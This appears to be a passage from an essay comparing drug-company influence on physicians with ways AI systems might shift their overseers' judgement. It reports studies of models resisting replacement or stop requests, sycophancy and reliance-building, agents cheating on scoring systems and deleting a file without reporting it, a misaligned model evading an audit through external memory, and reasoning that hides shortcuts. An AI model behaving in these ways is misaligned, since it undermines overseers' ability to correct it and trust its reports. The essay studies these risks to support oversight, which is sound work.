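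In 1983, the physician Jerry Avorn and the health researcher Stephen Soumerai reported a trial of what is now called academic detailing, in which independent educators visit physicians in their offices, as sales representatives do, but teach the evidence on which treatments work best. *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings*, a later guide, describes a trial of the same size, which randomly assigned 435 physicians to receive either visits from clinical pharmacists or written materials. The visits significantly changed what physicians prescribed, and physicians who had more follow-up visits changed more. The evidence that additional visits had an effect is weaker, because physicians who already liked the advice may have been happier to see the pharmacist again.

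In *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 118 studies and judged that 36 had the lowest risk of bias. In 25 of those 36, at least one kind of prescribing improved significantly. The share of patients using the drugs in question typically moved by 4.0% in the intended direction. This is good evidence that academic detailing can work. However, a study that measures several kinds of prescribing has several chances to find an improvement, and Avorn, a co-author of the review, helped develop the method.

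Hearing from an independent educator doesn't necessarily make physicians better at spotting a representative's bias. When Loewenstein and colleagues gave people both conflicted and unconflicted advice, people weighed the two properly only if they received both at the same time and knew which was which, and only if the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A physician who sees an independent pharmacist in March and a representative in May gets the advice months apart, which makes the two much harder to compare.

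Educators' visits probably work for the same reasons that sales visits do. They are short and personal, and they repeat a few recommendations. So they can help even physicians who don't realize that marketing affects them. The benefit also depends on the educator being right, and it may fade if sales representatives keep visiting after the educator stops.

France tried to improve drug sales visits with a charter that, since 2004, has required representatives to give physicians approved information about their products. The French National Authority for Health found the charter ineffective and hard to supervise, according to a 2017 review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*. A supervisor would have to know what representatives say in thousands of private conversations.

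### Relying on self-control

Disclosure still allows a physician to accept lunch from a drug company and an adviser to exaggerate. A gift ban removes much of that choice, and random assignment with outside checks removes even more. Independent visits depend partly on physicians, who don't have to resist anything to benefit from them but do have to act on the advice while drug representatives keep visiting.

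Safeguards that don't depend on self-control have worked better. In the opioid study, which offers the most direct comparison, bans on representatives were associated with nearly twice the reduction that disclosure rules were, though both effects were small and the difference could be due to chance. In the dots experiment, disclosure helped by leading many advisers to refuse the conflict. The third who accepted it anyway gave advice that was not significantly less biased than that of advisers who kept theirs secret. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly as soon as they worked under different rules.

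The 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat is a poor guide to what a hospital could achieve, because the auditors there started from a very low standard and their reports were checked against a physical measurement. Hospital rules had neither advantage, and they cut the average promoted drug's market share by less than two percentage points.

Rules also need someone to make them work. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers questioned at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' conflict-of-interest policies.

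Rules also don't necessarily get stricter over time. *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies* (Bhat, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) graded the policies of 30 leading US medical schools in 2023 and compared them with 2014. Most of the schools prohibited gifts, but none earned an A overall. The average score changed little, from 32.7 out of 42 in 2014 to 31.7 in 2023. The number of schools with a model policy fell from eight to two for attending companies' promotional events and from seven to one for consulting. Only 11 schools sent in their policies, so the study may have missed unpublished rules at the others.

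At every school, at least one of the 13 leaders checked in Open Payments had accepted industry money in 2023. Of the 120 deans, 20 had done so, and 14 of those had taken more than $5,000. A gift ban can spare ordinary physicians from having to refuse lunch, but a school may find it harder to adopt strict rules on consulting fees when some of its own leaders would have to give them up.

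## The argument from professionals to AI overseers

Hospitals began restricting gifts and sales visits only after decades of experience with drug marketing. AI developers have overseen capable AI systems for just a few years, and there is little direct evidence on whether those systems shift their overseers' judgement. The main reason to expect it is an argument from the record of physicians and regulators, which has five premises:

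1. Sustained contact with an interested party shifts trained people's judgement without bribery, and often without their noticing.
2. The shift comes about through favours, selected information, familiarity and dependence.
3. An AI system may have a stake in its overseers' decisions, or training may have made it behave as if it had one.
4. An AI system has access to the same channels of influence.
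5. Overseers are no better protected than physicians or regulators.

The conclusion is that overseers' judgement may drift toward what the system favours, even if the system never lies.

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a new model is ready for release. There are 2,000 test logs, too many to read, so the engineer asks a model already in use to pick out and summarise the twenty that matter most. The summaries are accurate, but they leave out the two most worrying logs, and the engineer approves the release. A physician who hears only about the trials that went well is misled in the same way, by accurate but incomplete information.

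The studies of meals and sales visits support the first two premises well for physicians, but the evidence for regulators is weaker. Physicians typically shifted by only a few percent, so these precedents give more reason to expect a small, steady bias in overseers than a collapse of their judgement.

A drug company clearly has an interest in what physicians prescribe, because it makes money from the prescriptions. The claim that an AI system has any comparable interest is the most doubtful part of the argument.

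### Goals and habits

An AI system might pursue a goal that its overseers' decisions affect, such as finishing a task or staying in use. Or it might have no such goal, only a habit of telling evaluators what they like to hear because training rewarded that, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, defines deception without reference to what a system intends. An output is deceptive if it gives someone a belief at odds with the system's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the system stands to gain. One could define a stake in the same way, by what a system gains instead of what it wants. But then someone has to say what counts as a gain, and the answer is different for a goal and for a habit, for example when overseers ask a system whether they should replace it with a newer one.

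| Situation | System with the goal of staying in use | Sycophantic system |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer wants to replace it | Gives reasons to wait | Agrees that it is time for a change |
| The overseer wants to keep it | Agrees | Agrees |
| Two overseers disagree | Gives both the same advice | Tells each of them they are right |

An overseer who wants to keep the system hears the same thing from either kind of system, so a single conversation can't show which kind it is.

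A system with the goal of staying in use would push all overseers' judgement the same way, as a sales force does. A sycophantic system would push each overseer further toward what they already thought, so a sceptic would become more sceptical. The group would then not drift in any one direction unless most overseers wanted the same thing, as they may well at a company where everyone has worked for months toward a release.

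### Tests of self-preservation

The theoretical argument that most goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown is about idealised agents, so researchers have tested what today's language models do when a decision concerns their own replacement.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had 23 models judge 1,000 invented software upgrades. In each one, a newer system scored better on average than the system in use, by at most 5 percentage points. Every model judged each upgrade twice, first in the role of the system in use and again in the role of the newer system. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent judge would give the same answer. The researchers counted how often a model rejected an upgrade in the first role but recommended it in the second.

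Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their answers in this way in more than 40% of cases, and one did so in 77.7%. Models in the role of the old system cited switching costs and operational risks that were not in the scenario, but described the same costs as negligible when in the role of the new one. Reversals were most common when the new system was only slightly better and either answer was easy to defend.

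The models may just have been playing their assigned roles. To check this, the researchers also had them judge the upgrades as outsiders. These verdicts consistently matched the ones the models gave as the newer system. For the models with the highest rates, they matched the verdicts given as the old system poorly or not at all, so most of the inconsistency came from the role that faced replacement. This doesn't rule out role-playing, because the newer system had better scores, and a model simply arguing for it would still have sounded impartial.

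The results also depended heavily on the wording and the model. One model's rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% when its instructions told it to accept replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. But in a follow-up that used real models' test results, it accepted replacement at least half the time by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. So its consistency may come more from deference than from good judgement.

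Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested something closer to ordinary work. They inserted a stop request at a random point in records of software tasks and observed how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the real operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model in any setting was 11.7%.

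Most rates were higher when the models had no way to check a signature. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped almost every time when it could check, but failed to stop in 23.0% of cases when it couldn't. Some of the increase may be sensible caution about impostors. In the same conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had planted in the data it was reading.

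The reasons models gave had more to do with the task than with survival. Some called the request suspicious, while others put the task first or said they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In 18.5% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. These stated reasons may not reflect what caused the behaviour, and about half of the failures on one set of tasks came with no explanation.

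A model that puts its task ahead of a request to stop behaves as if it had a stake in its overseer's decision, but this stake lasts only as long as the task. Biyani and colleagues did not test for goals a model might have acquired in training. Their test also can't detect the kind of influence this argument is about because, as they point out, an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop.

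Sceptics doubt that such experiments reveal goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it. It objects that many studies of scheming use elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to encourage bad behaviour. A model given two conflicting aims may simply be following instructions when it sometimes acts on the one that involves avoiding shutdown.

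This objection is strong against the invented upgrades, where the instructions gave the model its role. It is weaker against the developer sessions, which came from real work, although even there the model had one instruction to finish and another to stop. The experiments are fair evidence that some models' recommendations change when their own replacement is at issue, but much weaker evidence that a lasting goal explains the change.

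### Favouring something without pursuing it

A system can also have a bias that looks self-interested without having any goal. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries for 495 matched pairs of jobs, one related to AI and one not. Changing only the job title to the AI-related one raised the estimates by about 10%, but the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. When asked for advice about careers, studies, investments or start-ups, the models also tended to recommend AI, which appeared in 75% of their lists.

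If an engineer asked one of these models whether to spend a safety budget on AI tools or human reviewers, the answer might favor the tools. A drug company's representative would give similarly slanted advice to make a sale, but the models may just have absorbed a lot of enthusiastic writing about AI.

Developers also use models to grade other models' answers, and these judges may favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions and tended to rank their own answers higher than the other judges did. Even a model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of rankings did this. Hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The models were probably favouring a familiar style or kind of evidence, rather than recognising their own answers.

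The size of this bias is disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of it and found that the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the effect. Those studies often used questions that the judge had itself answered wrongly. Such questions tend to be hard, and an unsure judge may pick its own wrong answer by chance. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no preference among models for their own text over other models' text, although the models shared a general preference for model-written text.

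Shared taste would still matter to an overseer who uses one model to check another. A model that grades work in its own style could miss errors even if it gained nothing from the result, much as SEC accountants may have missed the errors of auditors who shared their training.

### Training that rewards agreement

The evidence that AI models are sycophantic is stronger than the evidence that they have goals, and sycophancy is easier to explain. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a preference model to predict those choices. They then train the main model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training makes agreement more common without anyone planning it.

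People seem to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, and had more confidence in both the ability and the integrity of the sycophantic model. Across five studies with 3,075 participants, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most people preferred a sycophantic style when they had a choice. They preferred it because it made them feel understood, not because the advice was better.

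*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

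The flagged conversations were mostly about topics like relationships and health, so they are weak evidence about engineers who evaluate software. Users may also have good reasons to defer to an AI system, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone, and many now also train models on examples generated from written principles, which could include a rule against flattery.

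Some users notice flattery and discount it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 1.3% reported that sycophancy had damaged trust. One user complained that they couldn't trust its evaluation. The 1.3% figure doesn't measure how many people noticed sycophancy, because most who did would have had no reason to post about it.

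So the third premise is plausible in its weaker form. Training can make a system behave as if it had a stake in its evaluators' approval, even if it has none in its own survival. But a system that seeks approval would agree with an overseer who wanted to shut it down. The argument needs a further condition to explain a drift in the system's favour, such as overseers who all want a release, or a reward that grows as people come to depend on the system.

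### How much developers rely on their own models

AI systems have access to most of the channels that influence physicians and regulators. A model can't buy an engineer lunch, as drug companies do for physicians, but it can save the engineer an afternoon of work. It can choose which results to include when it summarises tests. Engineers who use it every day become familiar with it, and they come to depend on it when it produces more code than they have time to read.

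Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or over 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Its staff also use its most capable models extensively for research, according to *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026), which summarizes the company's August risk report. An earlier risk report included a review by Claude, so Anthropic also relies on its models for safety assessment.

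Models also increasingly help decide what to do next. In an internal Anthropic experiment, researchers compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As the advice improves, following it makes more sense, and overseers have less reason to keep checking it. A physician who found that a drug representative was usually right would likewise have less reason to check the representative's claims.

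In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. An engineer who set the plan can at least compare the result with it. Planning and execution are harder to separate in model evaluation, because choices that seem minor, such as which logs to summarise, can determine the verdict.

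Access to a channel matters only if an AI system can use it to change people's minds. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts who had an incentive to persuade. But the specialists they surveyed disagreed about how well AI persuasion would work on overseers.

### A model of growing reliance

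An AI system that can only give advice may seem safe, since people are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how this freedom could shrink with use. Let e be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the system's advice. After each round of advice, e changes to

e′ = (1 − d) × e + h × (1 − e)

Here h is how strongly the system's messages build reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − e slows growth as less of the person's behaviour remains independent.

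The table uses illustrative values, not measurements of real people. It starts from no reliance, with h = 0.05.

| Rounds of advice | Reliance with no fading (d = 0) | Reliance with fading (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 14 | 51% | 39% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% |

Without fading, reliance passes 50% after 14 rounds and keeps rising toward 100%, but with fading it levels off at 50%, because each round then adds and removes 2.5 percentage points.

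Oberman then works out when a system rewarded for user approval would benefit from building reliance. In each round, the system can give the most useful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the person more dependent, for instance by flattering them. The second kind gets less approval at first but can lead to more later, because Oberman assumes that people who rely on a system more also question its answers less and rate them higher.

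In Oberman's example, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units and removes 1% of the person's remaining independence. Full reliance would add one unit of approval per round, reliance doesn't fade, and approval is discounted by 5% for each round of delay. One such message at the start of a session therefore adds 0.01 units of approval to every later round, before discounting. After discounting, these gains total 0.097 units over a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is more.

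If the session never ended, the system's best strategy in this example would be to build reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47%, and then give only the most useful answers. Someone who started observing the system after that point would see nothing wrong with its messages.

The exact threshold applies only to this example, but the same system with the same reward could be harmless in short sessions and build dependence in long ones. A pre-release check of people's initial reliance on the system would not reveal this. Oberman shows that a firm cap on reliance would limit how much control a person could lose from then on. Resetting reliance often enough would remove the system's incentive to build it. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice the person had already followed.

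A reset may be harder than it sounds, because the user still remembers earlier sessions after the system's memory is cleared. An engineer who opens a new chat each morning will probably trust the system about as much as the day before.

The model is deliberately simple. In each round, a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. This leaves out people who use the advice to form a better plan of their own, which is what a good evaluator would try to do. The model also represents reliance with a single number, although an engineer might trust an AI's code and distrust its account of its own risks. Bad advice never lowers reliance in the equation, whereas some ChatGPT users lost trust when they noticed flattery.

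Greater reliance also doesn't always mean worse decisions. Oberman measures what people could still be sure of achieving if the advice turned against them. Someone who completely followed a well-meaning adviser might do as well as before, or better, but have no protection if the adviser changed. This reliance makes them vulnerable, but it distorts their decisions only once the advice is worse than their better-informed judgement.

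The paper reports no experiments on people or AI systems. It describes what an ideal approval-seeking system would do, and training might never produce one that plans sixteen rounds ahead. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the human preferences used in training are short-term, so approval in a later conversation may not affect how a model learns to answer in an earlier one.

However, it may be too optimistic to assume that dependence-building messages lower approval. In the sycophancy experiments, people immediately gave flattering answers higher ratings. If dependence-building messages don't lower approval either, building reliance is worthwhile in Oberman's model however short the session, as long as another round follows. Training on immediate approval could then produce a system that makes people more dependent, even if it has no long-term strategy. The argument's conclusion seems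 more likely to come about this way than through a system that secretly plans to stay in use, although this depends on overseers reacting to flattery as the participants did.

### How well overseers resist

Overseers of AI systems usually know more about those systems than physicians know about marketing, and their job includes being suspicious. But drug representatives still influenced many physicians who expected them to be biased. Some of the best evidence on how people oversee AI comes from developers who approve a coding tool's actions one at a time.

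By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran many kinds of command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this isn't necessarily careless. To find out whether people were still paying attention, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced one request with one for a clearly dangerous command.

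Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline may have another cause, since people who approve everything quickly are likely to get through more requests. The testers also had less to lose than real overseers, because they were not working on their own code.

Nobody tried to persuade the testers, and the dangerous command came with no reassuring explanation. The testers seem to have stopped checking requests because the earlier ones had been fine. This supports the premise that familiarity weakens oversight, and shows that it can do so within a single session even if the system has no stake in the outcome. It doesn't show that a system could steer a careful evaluator toward a particular decision.

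Anthropic's remedy was to have an automated classifier, instead of the user, check most actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. The company also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Anthropic sells the tool and benefits if it interrupts customers less often, but that is the company's interest and not the model's. A model graded the harm in those sessions, so people used one AI system's judgement to decide how much to rely on another.

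Experience may make people more selective rather than simply less careful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Instead of approving each step in advance, they stepped in when something seemed wrong. That works well for errors that are easy to see, but it would not have helped the engineer whose summaries were all accurate.

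Users also pay more attention to some decisions than to others. They reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They probably rejected some of those plans because they wanted something else, so the gap doesn't directly measure vigilance. Still, overseers may stay more independent if they make a few substantial decisions than if they approve hundreds of small requests.

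## Where AI differs from drug companies and regulated firms

An AI system can't buy an engineer dinner or offer a job, and the engineer can erase its memory or read the reasoning it wrote before it answered, which no physician can do with a sales representative. But unlike a sales representative, an AI system can talk to all of its overseers at once and may write the analysis they use to decide how much access to give it. Some of these differences make the precedents a worse guide to AI, while others suggest that the precedents understate the risk.

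### No job to offer and no known interest

An AI model has no salary to offer its overseers, which weakens the comparison with the revolving door, where much of the influence depended on the hope of a job. Overseers probably also feel less need to reciprocate, since people seem to feel less warmth about a gift they expected, and a model gives the same help to every user. But the SEC's accountants missed their old firms' errors without any job on offer, and familiarity with a model and dependence on it can influence overseers without a gift.

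Physicians at least know which way to correct for a drug company's influence, because the company wants to sell more of its drug, but overseers of an AI system often lack that knowledge. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested how often AI agents fooled the scoring system instead of doing a task properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

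Cheating on a task isn't the same as swaying an overseer, but a range this wide makes it hard to generalise about the goals of AI systems as one can about those of drug companies. A model with no consistent slant won't push its overseers in any one direction, but overseers who guess wrongly about a model's slant will make their own judgement worse. Suppose a model soundly estimates that a new system has a 10% chance of a serious fault. An engineer who assumes the model favours release might double the figure to 20% and hold back a good system. The remedy is to measure the slant, which is easier with a model than with a person.

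### Retraining, erasing and copying

An AI developer can retrain a biased system rather than ban it the way a hospital might ban a biased drug representative. This is an advantage once someone notices the bias, but an overseer whose own judgement has shifted may not notice it.

Retraining can also make a test less informative. Suppose a test wrongly passes a flawed model 10% of the time, and a developer retrains until a version passes. If retraining never fixes the flaw and each version has the same independent chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that a flawed version will pass within ten attempts.

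Erasing an AI system's memory leaves the overseer's memory intact and misses anything the system has saved elsewhere. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a study in which a deliberately misaligned model used an external memory to evade oversight, and Anthropic's alignment audit failed to detect it. The study reveals a gap in the audit, but because the model was made to be misaligned, it doesn't show how ordinary models behave.

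Developers' ability to test identical copies of a model weakens the comparison most. They can ask two copies the same question and change one detail, such as whether the model itself faces replacement, to see what it would otherwise have said. Nobody can rerun a drug representative's visit to a clinic to see what would have happened without the free lunch. But testing copies of a model doesn't show what its overseer would otherwise have decided, because nobody can copy the overseer.

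The copy also has to behave in the test as it would at work. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits and scored 43% of transcripts as showing that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results are too favourable. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

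### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A physician who could read a drug representative's reasoning would know which trials the representative had decided not to mention. An accident at Google showed that how much overseers can learn from a model's reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

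Google's fuller account, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who counted only those would have thought the model was improving.

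In a comparable run, Google removed the training process's access to the reasoning, and discussion of shortcuts stayed about level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But the run was small and not part of any production model, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Written reasoning therefore remains useful to overseers, provided developers don't train against it. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

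Developers can break this rule without meaning to. AI Safety Turkey reports that the code that scored Claude Mythos during training accidentally had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of cases, and that Anthropic was unsure how much this mattered. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody had measured this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

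Reading a model's reasoning is also less useful for detecting habits than for detecting plans. A model that flatters its evaluator because training rewarded flattery may do so without any thought of influence. And if an engineer has stopped checking a usually reliable assistant, the assistant's reasoning won't reveal it, because the engineer's behavior is what changed.

### One adviser for many overseers

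A drug company needs many representatives to reach the country's physicians, and they differ in skill and in what they choose to say. One AI model can advise every overseer at several companies at once. If it understates a risk, the overseers may all understate it too, and checking one another's work then gives them little protection.

Asking several models helps less than one might expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together exactly. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

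Say each adviser's typical error is s, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is r. If n advisers give estimates and someone takes the average, its typical error is

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

The table gives this as a percentage of one adviser's error.

| Correlation between errors | Average of 3 advisers | Average of 10 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 58% | 32% |
| 0.2 (typical of people) | 68% | 53% |
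| 0.77 (Spiro's models) | 92% | 89% |

Averaging three people's estimates instead of relying on one person's cuts the error by about a third, but averaging three models' estimates cuts it by only 8%. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the advisers share. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap in multiple-choice tests. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

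Part of the overlap may have an innocent cause because, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out, some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. If the same questions are hard for both, that figure could reach 100% even though neither model has influenced the other. An overseer who wants a second opinion has the same problem whatever the cause.

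It is less clear that people absorb the models' errors. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. The human forecasts moved toward those the models would have produced, but no more than expected if the forecasters were just becoming more accurate. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

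If many overseers rely on the same AI model, a small mistake could become widespread, even if no overseer's judgement shifts more than a typical physician's. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. But a developer that finds a fault in a shared model can correct it for everyone at once. A small slant is also easier to detect across hundreds of overseers than in one, as it was with physicians.

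### Advice fitted to each person

Drug representatives tailored their approach to each physician, but this took a database and a visit that cost around $213. A model can adapt every answer to its reader at almost no cost. Thirty experts at a workshop in Valencia in March 2026 warned that a system tuned too closely to one user could amplify that user's biases or become a means of manipulation (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*). They also thought that slight, persistent influence might be more dangerous than an obvious attack because it can build up unnoticed.

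These are expectations, not measurements. But a method that drug companies paid for when it was expensive is likely to spread once it is nearly free, so this difference strengthens the worry.

Unlike most sales visits, conversations with an AI model leave a record, so a developer can compare what the model told two different overseers. But someone who searched that record only for bad advice could miss messages that increase reliance. Oberman notes that, in the mathematical model of growing reliance, a message can make people more reliant while recommending exactly what they would have done anyway.

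### When the system supplies the analysis

Banks and drug companies supply much of the information that regulators use to judge them, but an AI system can also do part of the evaluator's work. While evaluating Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff were short of time and used the model to debug the software that tested it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation in this way.

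Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude check its own conversations for misuse by customers. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). It names any harm, gives a priority score for human review and explains its assessment in a sentence. Self-assessment by Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

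If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the method would flag 780 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones out of every million. If reviewers don't have time to read them all, they will probably start with those that have the highest priority scores, so Claude's scores would largely determine what they see.

The dependence seems worthwhile in this case. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and Anthropic uses it alongside them. It would be a weaker check on the model's own conduct, since a model that had misled someone in a conversation might also give a misleading assessment of that conversation.

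Even an honest AI judge with no stake in the result can overrate a similar model. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The judge makes the same mistake as the model on nine of the 30 wrong answers and marks them right, and it wrongly marks down five of the 70 correct answers. The model then scores 74 instead of 70.

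An engineer may also work only with the employer's own models and never see a rival model's assessment of the evidence. This adds to the worry, but the engineer can easily address it by asking another company's model, since there is no obvious reason that model would favour the release. The two models may still make many of the same mistakes, and both may fail to suggest relying less on AI, just as no company promoted the older generic drug to oncologists.

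### The developer's own influence

A company may want its model approved regardless of how the model behaves. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and limits, in apparent violation of its promises to governments. Google said it had tested the model before release. Commercial pressure is enough to explain the late model card without supposing that Gemini influenced anyone.

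AI companies don't always judge their models as favourably as they could. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". It released the models despite the higher rating, which it attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

An engineer who is too lenient with a model may be thinking of a salary, the company's shares or colleagues who have worked on the release for months. The model's summaries may have swayed the engineer instead, or as well. The company can also influence the engineer through the model. Jenkins and colleagues distinguish AI agents that steer their users from developers that shape an agent's behaviour through default settings or commercial incentives. In their example, an agent's nudge to stand up looks the same whether the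 agent gives it because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk or mainly because an insurer requires it.

An experiment could help separate these influences. Suppose a company collects test logs from 40 of its models, all of which a panel with plenty of time has judged unready for release. It removes the names from the logs and asks engineers whether to approve each model. A coin toss determines whether the engineer is told that the model belongs to their own company or to a firm that doesn't compete with it. A second coin toss determines whether a person or the model under review summarizes the logs. The table shows invented approval rates for three possible explanations of the engineers' leniency.

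| What the engineer hears and reads | Employer's influence only | Model's influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another firm's model, person's summary | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Own company's model, person's summary | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Another firm's model, model's summary | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Own company's model, model's summary | 35% | 30% | 45% |

Withholding approval is always correct, so the 20% approval rate in the top row is ordinary error. If approvals rise only when engineers believe the model is their company's, the employer is the more likely influence, and if they rise only with the model's summary, the product is the more likely influence.

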